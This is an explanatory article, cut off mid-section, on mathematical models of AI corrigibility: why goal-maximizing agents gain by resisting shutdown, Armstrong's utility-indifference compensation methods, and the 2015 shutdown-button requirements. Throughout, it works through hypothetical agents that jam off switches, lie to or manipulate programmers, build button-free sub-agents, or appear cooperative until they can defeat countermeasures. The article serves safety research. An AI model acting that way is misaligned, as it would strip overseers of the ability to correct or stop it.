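# Safety layers for AGI agents: mathematical models of corrigibility and utility indifference

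## Background: goal-seeking agents and why an off switch may fail

An artificial agent is corrigible if it does not resist when authorized people try to switch it off or change its goals. Ordinary machines, such as lathes and elevators, have this property without anyone designing it, because they have no goals that a stop could set back. An agent that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal may resist, because being switched off or given a new goal could hinder its current one. The concern is greatest for AGI agents, hypothetical autonomous systems that match or exceed people at general problem solving, since they might find ways to interfere that nobody foresaw.

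Since 2010, researchers have studied the problem with small mathematical models. They write down the goal, the button and the agent's options, then calculate what the agent would do. Most of these models describe the agent in the same way.

### States, actions and rewards

The picture is the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard description of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. In the notation of Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, it has five parts, $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$:

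- $S$ is the set of world states. A state $s$ describes the whole situation at one time step: how many cars a factory has built, whether a button is down, what people have decided.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the agent.
- $P(s'|s,a)$ is the transition probability, the chance that the world enters state $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- $R(s,s')$ is the reward function, which scores the single step from $s$ to $s'$.
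- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every state. The agent's utility is the discounted sum of its rewards, $R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$, and the value function $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward it can expect from state $s$ onward. The best possible policy, $\pi^*$, has a value function $V^*$ that satisfies

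$$V^*(s) = \max_{a \in A} \sum_{s' \in S} P(s'|s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr)$$

In words, for each action, the agent considers every state that might follow, adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of continuing from that state, weights the result by the state's probability, and sums the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The past can still matter, because a state can contain a full record of it, as in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020).

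Weighting outcomes by probability in this way gives the expected utility of an action. In a small example from Holtman, a factory agent can take a bet that either quadruples car production or reduces it to nothing. Declining leaves production at 1 unit. If the chance of winning is 25.0001%, the bet is worth 0.250001 × 4 = 1.000004 units, so the agent takes it. Most people would refuse because they also want a factory to be predictable, but the formula includes that preference only if someone writes it into $R$.

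### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to stay on

None of the five parts mentions survival, and yet a reason to avoid shutdown falls out of the arithmetic. Take an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each new car, builds ten cars per step, and has $\gamma$ = 0.9. If nobody ever stops it, its value is 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100. Once people have switched it off it builds nothing, so the off state has value 0. Suppose there is an even chance that someone presses the off button at the end of the present step, and no chance of a press later. The agent can build as usual, or it can give up this step's production to jam the button:

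- Build: 10 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0) = 55
- Jam: 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90

If the probability of a press is $p$, building without jamming the button yields an expected 100 − 90$p$ cars, so the agent jams the button unless $p$ is below 1/9. Below that threshold, it leaves the button alone only because jamming would lose more cars than it saves.

The best-known form of the general argument is in Omohundro (2007), *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. In that paper, a "drive" is a tendency that a system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it. The usual example is a robot that plays chess. As Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his lecture on the paper, a robot that is off plays no more chess, so its utility function ranks any action that leads to being switched off very low. Roboticists tend to answer that they can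 always unplug the robot. Omohundro (2013) responded to this in *Rational agents have universal drives*. If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, then stopping the roboticist permanently becomes a useful step toward more chess, and nothing in a utility function about chess counts against doing so.

A change of goal works the same way. If someone rewrites the robot's utility function so that it also plays checkers, it will play less chess, and it judges this prospect by its current utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that an agent free to rewrite itself will in effect keep its goal if it foresees what a rewrite would do and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that doesn't meet the second condition may change its own goal. In the paper's example, a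 chess program finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. Goal preservation is useful to a designer who wants to avoid this, but it becomes a problem when the current goal is wrong and people want to replace it.

An agent can resist shutdown without fearing death. Some commentators have objected that a machine would resist only if someone programmed it to protect itself, but *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that the behavior comes from maximizing expected utility, because an agent cannot achieve its objective once it is off. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds even the word "drive" misleading. He notes that people file tax returns to avoid trouble with nearly everything else they want, without any inner urge to file. He also thinks that for software,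 which can copy itself, keeping the goal may be more basic than keeping any particular machine running. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, would drop talk of drives and secondary goals altogether and speak of "unintended instrumental actions", because the formal model contains only a utility function, a model of the environment and a choice of actions. In such a model, an agent has an incentive to jam its off switch if jamming it has higher expected utility than leaving it alone.

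The argument applies to almost any goal, but it fails for goals that Omohundro (2016) calls "perverse" in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, such as the goal of turning oneself off. An agent might also delete a part of its utility function that takes too many resources to store, or adopt a new aim so that others will believe its threats or promises. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a more serious condition, that the argument holds when the agent treats its goal as settled and human intervention as interference that carries no information about what the goal should have been. The fixed-goal agents in the examples above meet this condition.

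*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes the phrase "almost any goal" precise for MDPs. Suppose an agent can move left, move right or enter a terminal state, which it can never leave. The right side contains a copy of everything on the left plus some further options. For any reward function that makes left the best choice, swapping the rewards of matching states gives one that makes right the best choice, but the reverse does not always work. Right is therefore optimal for more reward functions than left, and the terminal state is optimal for the fewest. For example, if each state carries a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 per step on average, while an agent that can settle in the better of two states gets 2/3. Models commonly represent shutdown as a terminal state, so only a very particular reward function makes shutting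 down the best move, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes in discussing the theorem.

This is a count of reward functions, but developers do not draw them at random. Turner and colleagues also restrict their claim to optimal policies, leave learned ones to future work, and make no prediction about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. Later critics have disputed how widely the incentive argument applies. An older objection, that nobody can predict anything about a system much more intelligent than people, seems weak. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) points out that someone playing chess against a far stronger program can predict who will win, though not which moves the program will make.

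### Emergency stops and new actuators

An agent's incentive to resist being switched off does no harm if the agent cannot act on it. In a 1951 radio address quoted by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Alan Turing imagined keeping machines in a subservient position by turning off the power at strategic moments, and this works well for most machines. A machine acts on the world through its actuators, such as motors, valves and brakes. Holtman notes that engineers can build an emergency off switch into the physical design of a self-driving car and make sure that no actuator under the car's control can damage the switch or keep people away from it. The software might well calculate that a stop lowers its score, but no action in $A$ changes what happens when somebody presses the switch.

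That assurance depends on knowing every actuator, so it fails once an agent can build new ones or take control of existing ones. According to Holtman, any sufficiently advanced AGI agent with an Internet connection can do this. His model accounts for this by letting $A$ contain every sequence of commands that the agent could send to any actuator or sub-agent (another agent that the first one builds or starts) that might ever exist. Commands to a device that does not exist yet have no effect. The model also assumes that, to the agent, there is no logical difference between a mechanical arm that follows digital commands and a person whom the agent can influence by sending messages. An engineer who wanted to keep the off switch out of the agent's reach would therefore have to protect it from devices that nobody has designed yet and from people the agent might persuade.

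Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that it is easy to program a simple agent to stop when a button is pressed. The difficulty begins when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating the programmers so that they never press it, or building new agents that have no button.

Omohundro expected added barriers to fail against a capable agent, which would treat each one as another problem to solve, for instance by building a proxy to do what it cannot do itself. Soares and colleagues make a similar case against subtracting utility for deception. The agent would still gain if its programmers held false beliefs about its goal, so it would have reason to search for ways of influencing them that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. Even if it found none, the designers would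 have built a machine that looks for ways around them. Soares and colleagues think a good design would avoid creating this incentive in the first place, rather than add a penalty to counteract it.

### Corrigibility and safety layers

Their paper sets at least four requirements for a corrigible agent. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage. It preserves people's ability to correct it, even while it modifies itself or creates other agents. They also wrote five formal requirements for the special case of a shutdown button. Holtman uses the word more narrowly, for an agent that will not resist attempts by authorized parties to change its utility function. This is close to the sense needed for the mathematical work.

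The broad and narrow senses require different things of an agent, and there is some disagreement about what to want from one, apart from how to build it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets aside honesty, repair and the preservation of safety measures as additions to the shutdown problem, and requires good shutdown behavior only in specified circumstances. It also does not forbid an agent from encouraging a shutdown request, because this may be desirable when the agent's own actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

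Corrigibility in either sense does not remove the need for a good goal. People can use it to fix a flaw only after they find the flaw, and Holtman warns that they might not survive discovering it. He therefore presents corrigibility as one safety layer among several and still recommends making the initial utility function as safe as possible. The term "safety layer" comes from the safety engineering of physical systems, where it means a part that engineers add to a system to lower one kind of risk and combine with other layers whose failures have different causes.

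Adding safety layers can reduce the chance of missing a dangerous event. If layer $i$ misses the event with probability $m_i$, and the layers fail independently, then all of them miss it with probability $m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots$. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this formula to attacks on AI systems. Two independent layers that each miss one event in a hundred together miss one in ten thousand. But if a single fault defeats both, the second layer adds nothing, and together they still miss one in a hundred. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines such correlated failures and observes that every safety technique depends on fallible bottlenecks, such as the people who write the safety code and devices that can malfunction.

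An agent with a reason to defeat its safeguards is a particularly bad shared cause of failure, because it can work against all of them at once. A layer that removes this reason is appealing largely because it would protect the other layers too.

### What a proof about a model shows

Engineers usually estimate a layer's failure rate by testing it. This is difficult for an AGI agent because they would need the layer before they have the agent, and a capable agent's first serious failure may be irreversible. These difficulties motivate the interest in proof, since a theorem that holds for every $S$ and every $P$ covers environments that no one has thought of, which tests cannot do.

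A proof about an agent covers only the model of that agent. Holtman calls any such result "a proof inside a model only" and compares bridge building. Engineers turn the drawing of a bridge into a computer model, simulate many plausible conditions, and check that the force on every steel beam stays below the strength of the steel divided by a safety factor, say 3. The check is exact within the simulations. The safety factor allows for what the model leaves out or gets wrong, such as uneven steel, extreme weather and oscillations that build up between the wind, the deck and the traffic, and no calculation inside the model can establish that 3 is enough. Similarly, a theorem about $\pi^*$ cannot establish that a system trained on data behaves like $\pi^*$. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attach this reservation to their own theorems, which support Omohundro's argument "at least insofar as these simple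 models apply to reality".

The assumptions can also determine the answer in ways that are easy to overlook. In a plain MDP, the reward function $R$ is not part of the world state, so no event can alter it. Holtman points out that an agent in such a model, however intelligent, therefore devotes no resources to protecting its reward function. If the modeler instead makes the reward function part of the world state, where people or accidents can change it, the agent has an incentive to protect it. Both results are correct, but the second is the relevant one for a physical machine, whose goal is stored in hardware that somebody can reach.

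## 2010 to 2017: Compensating an agent so that it does not mind a change

If designers cannot keep an off switch out of an agent's reach, they can try to change what the agent gains by interfering with the switch. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to do this. In its scenario, nobody is quite sure what motivates a powerful AI, so a person holds a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first sign that it has turned against people. This achieves little by itself, because the AI will first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

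If the AI values being blown up exactly as much as a successful takeover, it may still turn against people, but it no longer gains anything by seizing the detonator first. It even has a reason not to, because the extra step makes its plan more likely to fail. If seizing the detonator raises the risk of failure from 1% to 2%, the AI does better to leave it alone, and the person can then blow up the AI.

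To get this result directly, designers would have to find the utility of a takeover and give destruction the same number. Armstrong remarks that if they could find that number, they would do better to set it to zero or minus infinity. His method is meant for utility functions that are too complicated for anyone to pick out what counts as a takeover. It requires access to the utility function and one event $X$ that designers can define precisely, such as a quantum measurement placed between the button and the explosives. The measurement lets the signal through with a probability $p$ close to 1 and otherwise blocks it. The designers then adjust the utility function so that the agent values both outcomes equally.

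### The arithmetic of compensation

Take an agent that gets 10 units of utility if people leave it on and 4 if they switch it off. The chance of a switch-off is one half, and the agent can prevent it at a cost of 1. If it does nothing, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If it disables the switch, it is sure to stay on and gets 10 − 1 = 9. So it disables the switch. The remedy is to add 6, the difference between the two branches, to the utility of being switched off:

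| | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 7 | 9 |
| 6 added to the switched-off branch | 10 | 9 |

With the compensation, leaving the switch alone is worth 10 to the agent whatever the chance of a switch-off, so the agent has no reason to give up even a little utility to change that chance.

The amount added has to be about right. With only 3 added, leaving the switch alone is worth 8.5, and the agent still disables it. With 9 added, being switched off is worth 13, and the agent will press the switch itself if it can. If it loses 1 unit of utility by pressing, it gets 12 that way and 11.5 by waiting. In this example any amount from 4 to 8 works, but only because the agent loses 1 unit by interfering. If it loses only 0.01, the range shrinks to between 5.98 and 6.02. A more capable agent can presumably interfere while losing less utility, which leaves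 less room for error.

### Matching worlds that share a past

A real agent faces many possible futures in each branch, and a single number doesn't cover them. Armstrong therefore groups possible worlds by their past. Let $E$ be a set of worlds with the same history up to $X$. It splits into $E_1$, the worlds in which the signal gets through, and $E_0$, those in which the measurement blocks it. If $\bar U(E_1)$ is the expected utility of a world in $E_1$, and likewise for $E_0$, the new utility of each world $\omega$ in $E_1$ is

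$$U'(\omega) = U(\omega) - \bar U(E_1) + \bar U(E_0)$$

All other worlds keep their old utility. In the example above, the formula gives 4 − 4 + 10 = 10. The utility of every world in $E_1$ changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If an orderly stop was worth 5 and a messy one 3, they are now worth 11 and 9.

The average of $U'$ over $E_1$ is $\bar U(E_1) - \bar U(E_1) + \bar U(E_0)$, which is the average over $E_0$. The worlds in $E$ look the same to the agent until $X$, so evidence that reaches it before $X$ can only rule out all of them or none, and the two averages stay equal. Armstrong concludes that the agent's decisions before $X$ are the same for every value of $p$.

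Worlds with different histories need separate corrections. In the discussion under his blog post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong gives an example with four worlds, in which the agent does or does not have a backup copy and does or does not get blown up. Each world is worth 2, except that being blown up without a backup is worth 0. If the four are equally likely, an explosion is worth 1 on average and no explosion is worth 2. A single correction would add 1 to both explosion worlds, making them worth 3 with a backup and 1 without. The agent is then indifferent only as long as it doesn't know whether it has a backup. If it learns that it has none, it wants to prevent the explosion, which is now worth 1 compared with 2 for no explosion. Separate corrections of 0 with a backup and 2 without keep it indifferent in both cases.

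A commenter in the same discussion objected that an agent indifferent to its own destruction could buy a lottery ticket and arrange to be destroyed if it loses. The agent would then survive almost only if it won, so destruction would seem to be worth as much as a win. The construction prevents this because it compares being destroyed after a lost draw with surviving after the same lost draw, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The trick does work against a cruder design in which the agent treats the chance of a button press as fixed, say at 25%. *Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, describes such an agent facing an asteroid that is 99% likely to hit the Earth. The agent takes over the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. Because it assumes a fixed 25% chance of a press, it now also assumes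 a 25% chance of a hit.

Armstrong chose a quantum measurement for $X$ because its probability stays constant and the agent cannot predict the result. If the agent could establish that the signal was certain to get through, $E_0$ would be a set of impossible worlds, and computing its expected utility would mean dividing zero by zero. So $p$ should be close to 1 but never equal to it.

### Letting the agent work out the amount

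The 2010 design covers a single event. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extended it to agents that go on working under a new goal. He had in mind agents that learn their values from people and may have reason to manipulate what they are taught. In one of his examples, an agent considers two moral views equally likely to be right, one that values cakes and one that values deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. It could ask its programmers which view is right, but it predicts that they would answer "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will still consider both views equally likely, and causing three deaths will have an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

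Armstrong derived a condition that rules this out: whatever fact one takes as given, no action may change how likely the agent expects each view to be correct. But he did not know how to build an agent that meets the condition, so he turned to compensation as a rougher and more direct method. Call the agent's present goal $U_N$ and the goal that people want to give it $U_S$, of which a goal of shutting down is one case. At first the agent maximizes $U_N + C$, where $C$ is a constant left over from earlier changes. When the authorized signal arrives, it switches to

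$$U_S - \mathbb{E}(U_S \mid \text{change}) + \mathbb{E}(U_N \mid \text{no change}) + C$$

The agent computes both expectations itself when the change happens, so the designer doesn't need to know the compensation in advance. If the agent expects 4 under the new goal and would have expected 10 under the old one, it adds 6. If a fire has already reduced the expectation under the old goal to 5, it adds 1. The "no change" case is well defined because, as in 2010, a random process almost always passes the signal on but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong's informal account of the method, suggests a chance of 1 in $10^{100}$.

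That account starts from how much compensation a person should accept for a change of values. A donor who gives £10 a day to one charity, and thinks a gift to a second charity is a tenth as useful, should be willing to switch if somebody else gives £9 to the first. The analogy suggests measuring both sides of the bargain by the old goal, $U_N$, and Armstrong's first formula did this by subtracting $\mathbb{E}(U_N \mid \text{change})$. The formula fails if the new goal, $U_S$, is the old one minus 10. Both goals lead to the same behavior, so the two expectations cancel and the agent tries to avoid the remaining loss of 10. If the new goal is the old one plus 10, the agent would give up as much as 10 units to bring about the change. Subtracting the expectation of $U_S$ instead fixes this, because any constant in $U_S$ then cancels.

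Before the change, the agent expects the first two terms of the corrected formula to sum to zero, whatever the new goal turns out to be, so it can influence only $\mathbb{E}(U_N \mid \text{no change})$. Armstrong's theorem follows from this. The agent acts purely on the old goal until the change and purely on the new one afterwards, and it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

The same cancellation has drawbacks. Suppose the agent can raise $U_N$ by $a$ before its goal changes or by $b$ afterwards. If $b$ is larger, the agent waits, but then never acts because it has a different goal by then. It also ignores any harm it does to its future goal, so it would sacrifice everything it is about to value for a tiny gain under its current goal. Armstrong accepts that this may be undesirable but regards it as inseparable from indifference.

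The method also assumes that the utilities are bounded and that the agent can predict its own later performance, although self-prediction raises known logical difficulties. The designers must specify which signals count, because Armstrong's agent accepts a change only through the prescribed channel. It resists all other changes, as it should when someone is trying to sabotage it. However, the agent will follow a bad rule for changing goals if the designers choose one.

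### Five methods for three purposes

More variants appeared after 2015, and *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) reduced them to one expression. An agent that changes from reward $R_N$ and policy $\pi_N$ to reward $R_S$ and policy $\pi_S$ should receive a compensatory reward of $V(R_N \mid \pi_N) - V(R_S \mid \pi_S)$, where $V$ is the agent's own estimate of the value. Later that year, *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong, 2017; revised with Xavier O'Rourke in 2018) separated three purposes that earlier papers had mixed: making rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence the event, making the agent act as if an event could not happen, and moving the agent smoothly from one goal to another. Three of the paper's five methods serve the first purpose.

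The simplest is the compound reward, which needs an event $X$ whose probability the agent cannot change:

$$R = I_X R_1 + (1 - I_X) R_0$$

Here $I_X$ is the probability of $X$ given what the agent has observed. A delivery robot might have one reward function for rainy days and another for dry ones. If the chance of rain is 30%, it weights them 0.3 and 0.7. It can't affect the weather, so it has nothing to manipulate.

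Human decisions are different, because an agent can influence them. The paper's running example is a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to people old enough to drink and later serves drinks. It gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It judges age by appearance and is right two times in three. In one case in a hundred, a human checks the attendee's ID. If the robot was wrong, the human corrects the wristband and the robot loses 1. The robot can also check an ID itself, but it loses 1 each time it does. For a young-looking attendee, the expected reward is about 0.99 for giving a wristband and then a drink, and 0 for withholding the wristband, so the robot gives wristbands to everyone.

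One remedy is the policy counterfactual. It replaces $X$ with the question whether $X$ would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy $\pi_0$:

$$I_Y(h) = \sum_s \mu(s \mid h)\, I_X(\pi_0, s)$$

In this formula, $\mu(s \mid h)$ is the probability that the world began in state $s$, given the history $h$, and $I_X(\pi_0, s)$ is the chance of $X$ from that state under the default. The agent then maximizes the compound reward with $Y$ in place of $X$. If the default is to check every ID, a drink earns the robot 1 only if the attendee would have received a wristband after a check, that is, if the attendee is old enough. Handing out undeserved wristbands no longer makes drinks more valuable, but the actual wristband also no longer determines the reward. The agent obeys the choice that people would have made in a hypothetical world, so the method doesn't suit people who want a button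 that works in the actual world.

The causal counterfactual restores that control. It uses two rare events that the agent cannot influence, $Y_1$ and $Y_0$, chosen so that $Y_1$ can occur only together with $X$ and $Y_0$ only together with its absence:

$$R = I_{Y_1} R_1 + I_{Y_0} R_0$$

For the robot, let $Y_1$ be "a human checks and the attendee is old enough" and $Y_0$ "a human checks and the attendee is too young". When the robot sees a wristband, it can exclude $Y_0$, because a human would have removed the wristband, so it can only gain by serving a drink. When it sees no wristband, it can exclude $Y_1$, so it can only lose by serving. The robot now serves drinks based on the actual wristband, but it gains nothing from the drinks by handing out wristbands, since they change neither people's ages nor how often humans check.

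For an off switch, $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ could be very unlikely quantum events that press the button or jam it. The agent cares only about these two events, so it has no motive to influence the person at the button. However, if the two events are equally likely, it will spend half its effort preparing for a world in which the person tries to press the button and fails, even when it knows that the person is about to press it.

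To change an agent's goal at a known time $t$, one might simply pay it by $R_N$ up to $t$ and by $R_S$ afterwards. That makes it shortsighted about the old goal and has it prepare early for the new one. Suppose that a farm robot's reward is for apples until $t$ and for mended fences after it. It can plant a tree that will bear 10 apples after $t$, pick 2 wild apples now, or sharpen tools that will let it mend 5 more fences later. Under the plain switch the three choices are worth 0, 2 and 5, so it sharpens tools. Armstrong's seamless transition adds a corrective reward just after $t$:

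$$C = V^*(R_N, h_{t+1}) - V(R_S, \pi_A, h_{t+1})$$

The first term is the highest value the agent could have expected under the old reward, and the second is the value it expects under the new reward when it follows its own policy $\pi_A$. The choices are now worth 10, 2 and 0, so the robot plants the tree, as it would if no change were coming, although it will never harvest the apples. This calculation assumes a single change at a fixed time. Holtman later derived a compensation term for agents that act over many steps and may receive the signal at any of them.

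### Indifference and disbelief

The compensated agent in the 2010 design plans as if it were sure the detonator will never go off, because its choices before $X$ are the same for every $p$, however close to zero. The remaining method, effective disbelief, makes this explicit.

Armstrong explains the equivalence with a coin. Someone who is certain that it will not come up heads bets on tails at any odds. Someone who thinks heads perfectly possible, but whose gains and losses don't count if it does come up heads, makes the same bets. For a reward-maximizing agent the rule is

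$$R' = (1 - I_X) R + c\, I_X$$

where $c$ is any constant. If the agent cannot affect the chance of $X$, the last term is the same whatever it does, and it behaves as though $X$ were impossible. If it can affect that chance, the equivalence breaks down, because a high $c$ gives it a reason to bring $X$ about and a low one a reason to prevent it. At the concert, designers can make the robot's rewards count only when a human checks an ID. It then acts as if humans always checked, and gives wristbands and drinks only to people whom it judges to be old enough, although it knows that checks are rare.

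A commenter on Armstrong's 2010 post proposed producing the same behavior with a false belief, by setting the probability of every world with an explosion to zero and scaling up the rest. Armstrong agreed that the effect would be the same but preferred compensation, which leaves the agent with the true probabilities and no false belief to discover. An intelligent system with altered probabilities might detect the tampering and, since it still prefers to survive, undo it. If $X$ did happen, the system would also have to cope with having seen an event it considered impossible.

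The agent's plans depend on which branch the designers adjust. If they raise the utility of the switched-off branch from 4 to 10, the agent plans as if it will stay on. Lowering the other branch from 10 to 4 would also make it indifferent, but Armstrong notes that it would then plan as if the shutdown always worked. He suggested using the first kind of adjustment for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle's answers would pass through a channel with a tiny chance of erasing them, and the designers would reset its utility when people read an answer to its utility when they don't. It would then have no motive to manipulate its readers.

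### What the compensation does not cover

An agent that plans as if the detonator will never go off may still guard against other countermeasures. The same commenter pointed out that it would avoid alarming the observer, who might call the power plant or have a second button, so it would appear cooperative until it could survive every other countermeasure. Armstrong granted most of this and replied only that the agent's need to deal with those countermeasures first might give people some time.

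Indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep the switch working. Armstrong warns that the agent may take it apart for raw materials. In the numerical example, if dismantling the switch loses the agent 1 unit of utility and the parts gain it 2, the agent gets 11 by dismantling the switch and 10 by leaving it, even with full compensation. A benefit from pressing the switch would count in the same way, if it came from the act of pressing and not from the switch-off. In *Learning values versus indifference*, Armstrong contrasts this agent with one that is uncertain about its values, which wants to preserve the process by which it learns them but also wants to manipulate the answers. The indifferent agent wants to do neither. Armstrong tried to design an agent that would want to preserve the learning process without wanting to manipulate the answers, but could not get it to work.

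The designs of 2010 and 2015 use a failed press as their baseline, so the agent values a successful press as much as one whose signal fails. *All the indifference designs*, Armstrong's survey of these methods, acknowledges that the relevant comparison is with people not pressing at all, and that people may behave very differently after pressing a button in vain. Suppose that the agent gets 10 if nobody presses, but only 7 after a failed press because alarmed operators find another way to hamper it. The compensation raises the value of a successful press to 7, so the agent will still give up as much as 3 to prevent people from pressing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a related case, in which the compensation equals what the agent expects once it has reached the state where people can press the button. Such an agent may gain by avoiding that state, or by turning itself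 into an agent without a button. The paper suggests instead matching the compensation to what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

Armstrong's preferred answer in the survey does not need failed presses. It starts from a default probability of a press, say 0.2. If the agent does something that raises this probability to 0.5, the design lowers the weight on the new reward by 0.3 and raises the weight on the old reward by 0.3, whether or not the press happens. The new reward then has a weight of 0.7 after a press and −0.3 without one. Its expected weight is 0.2 again, so the agent has not changed the expected balance between its goals. However, negative weights produce strange mixed rewards, and keeping all weights between 0 and 1 requires further conditions.

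The survey leaves open which of these methods an agent would keep if it could rewrite itself. In 2010 Armstrong thought an indifferent agent would likely pass its indifference on to improved versions, with exceptions, for instance if another party vowed to blow up all indifferent AIs. The first version of his 2017 paper states the problem mathematically, using a corrective term that subtracts only a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the new reward's value. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the transition is perfect, but the agent would not mind deleting itself and handing control to a sub-agent that pursues the old reward forever. With $\varepsilon$ above zero, the agent prefers to help its future goal when doing so does not reduce the old reward, but the new goal also affects its present choices. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the agent gives up 0.05 units of old reward for 1 unit of new reward, which it counts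 as 0.1.

Arbital credits the 2010 report with stating the problem precisely, but not with solving it. Because the compensation subtracts the expected value of the shutdown goal, damaging that goal increases the compensation, and an agent that can modify itself has no reason to keep its shutdown function. Soares and colleagues had argued this formally in 2015, when they tested a version of Armstrong's design against their requirements for a shutdown button.

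## 2015: Five requirements for a shutdown button, and the design that failed them

*Corrigibility*, the paper that gave the shutdown problem its usual form, appeared at a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. Armstrong wrote it with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI. Soares and colleagues had already conceded in the abstract, published three months earlier in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), that none of the proposals met every requirement. They nevertheless thought corrigibility so important that failing to achieve it would be "sufficient reason to give up on a project".

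Soares et al. chose a shutdown button because shutdown is the crudest form of correction and simple enough to formalize. They did not expect anyone to fit such a button to a real agent.

Soares and colleagues look for a special utility function because making an agent uncertain about its goal, so that it has a reason to listen to people, is not enough to make it accept shutdown. In their deliberately simple counterexample, programmers tell an agent to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans, and count on being able to express their dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent has reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it will still resist anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. Its uncertainty lets people correct its beliefs about what satisfies them, but not the programmers' mistake of telling it to maximize satisfaction.

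### The requirements

Suppose the programmers have written two utility functions. The normal goal, $U_N$, is their first attempt to say what they want, so they do not fully trust it. The shutdown goal, $U_S$, rewards shutting down safely. They must combine the two into a single function $U$ that meets at least these requirements:

1. If someone presses the button, $U$ gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
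2. $U$ gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. $U$ gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. $U$ gives it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes $U_N$.

Without the last requirement the problem would be trivial, since a machine that never does anything satisfies the other four. Later work most often drops or postpones requirement 4. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* presents the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version, which requires only that an agent shut down when someone presses the button and that it try neither to prevent nor to cause a press. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a design that meets requirements 1, 2, 3 and 5 but needs an extension to deal with new agents.

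### Why two goals do not simply add up

In the 2015 model the agent acts twice. It takes a first action $a_1$, makes one observation $o$, which shows whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action $a_2$. The first action can influence the observation, so the model gives a probability $p(o; a_1)$ for each observation after each first action. By the time of the second action nothing is uncertain any more, and the agent picks the $a_2$ with the highest $U(a_1, o, a_2)$. Call this choice $A_2(a_1, o)$. The agent picks its first action to maximize

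$$\mathbb{E}[U; a_1] = \sum_{o} p(o; a_1)\, U(a_1, o, A_2(a_1, o))$$

Any lying, jamming or building of new machines happens in $a_1$. The designers control only $U$.

The obvious choice is to let $U$ equal $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does. Let $U_S$ equal $c$ if the agent shuts down and less if it does not. An agent that maximizes $U_S$ alone shuts down whether $c$ is 1 or 1,000. But the size of $c$ matters to an agent that maximizes $U$, because it compares $c$ with the utility available from $U_N$.

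Suppose that honest work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and that the chance of a press is one half. The agent could also lie to the programmers, which reduces $U_N$ by 1 and lowers the chance of a press to 10%. Honesty is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5$c$, and lying is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1$c$, so the agent lies if $c$ is below 7.75. If it can instead provoke the programmers, which also reduces $U_N$ by 1 but raises the chance of a press to 90%, it does so if $c$ is above 10.25. The paper's first two theorems show that for any action that reduces $U_N$ and makes a press less likely, there is a value of $c$ low enough that the agent prefers it, and for any that reduces $U_N$ and makes a press more likely, there is a value high enough.

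Some actions of this kind are not manipulative. For example, an agent might put extra effort into making a sub-agent safe, which might reassure the programmers so that they leave the button alone. But an agent that strongly wants to be shut down and cannot reach the button could do deliberate harm until somebody presses it.

In this small model, setting $c$ to 10, the most the agent can get without a press, removes both incentives. A real designer wouldn't know that maximum in advance, and it would change over time. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery has more to lose from a shutdown, so it resists. If it suffers a loss instead, it may arrange to be shut down to escape the consequences.

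### The compensation term

The 2015 design therefore replaces the constant with a term $f$ that depends on the agent's first action:

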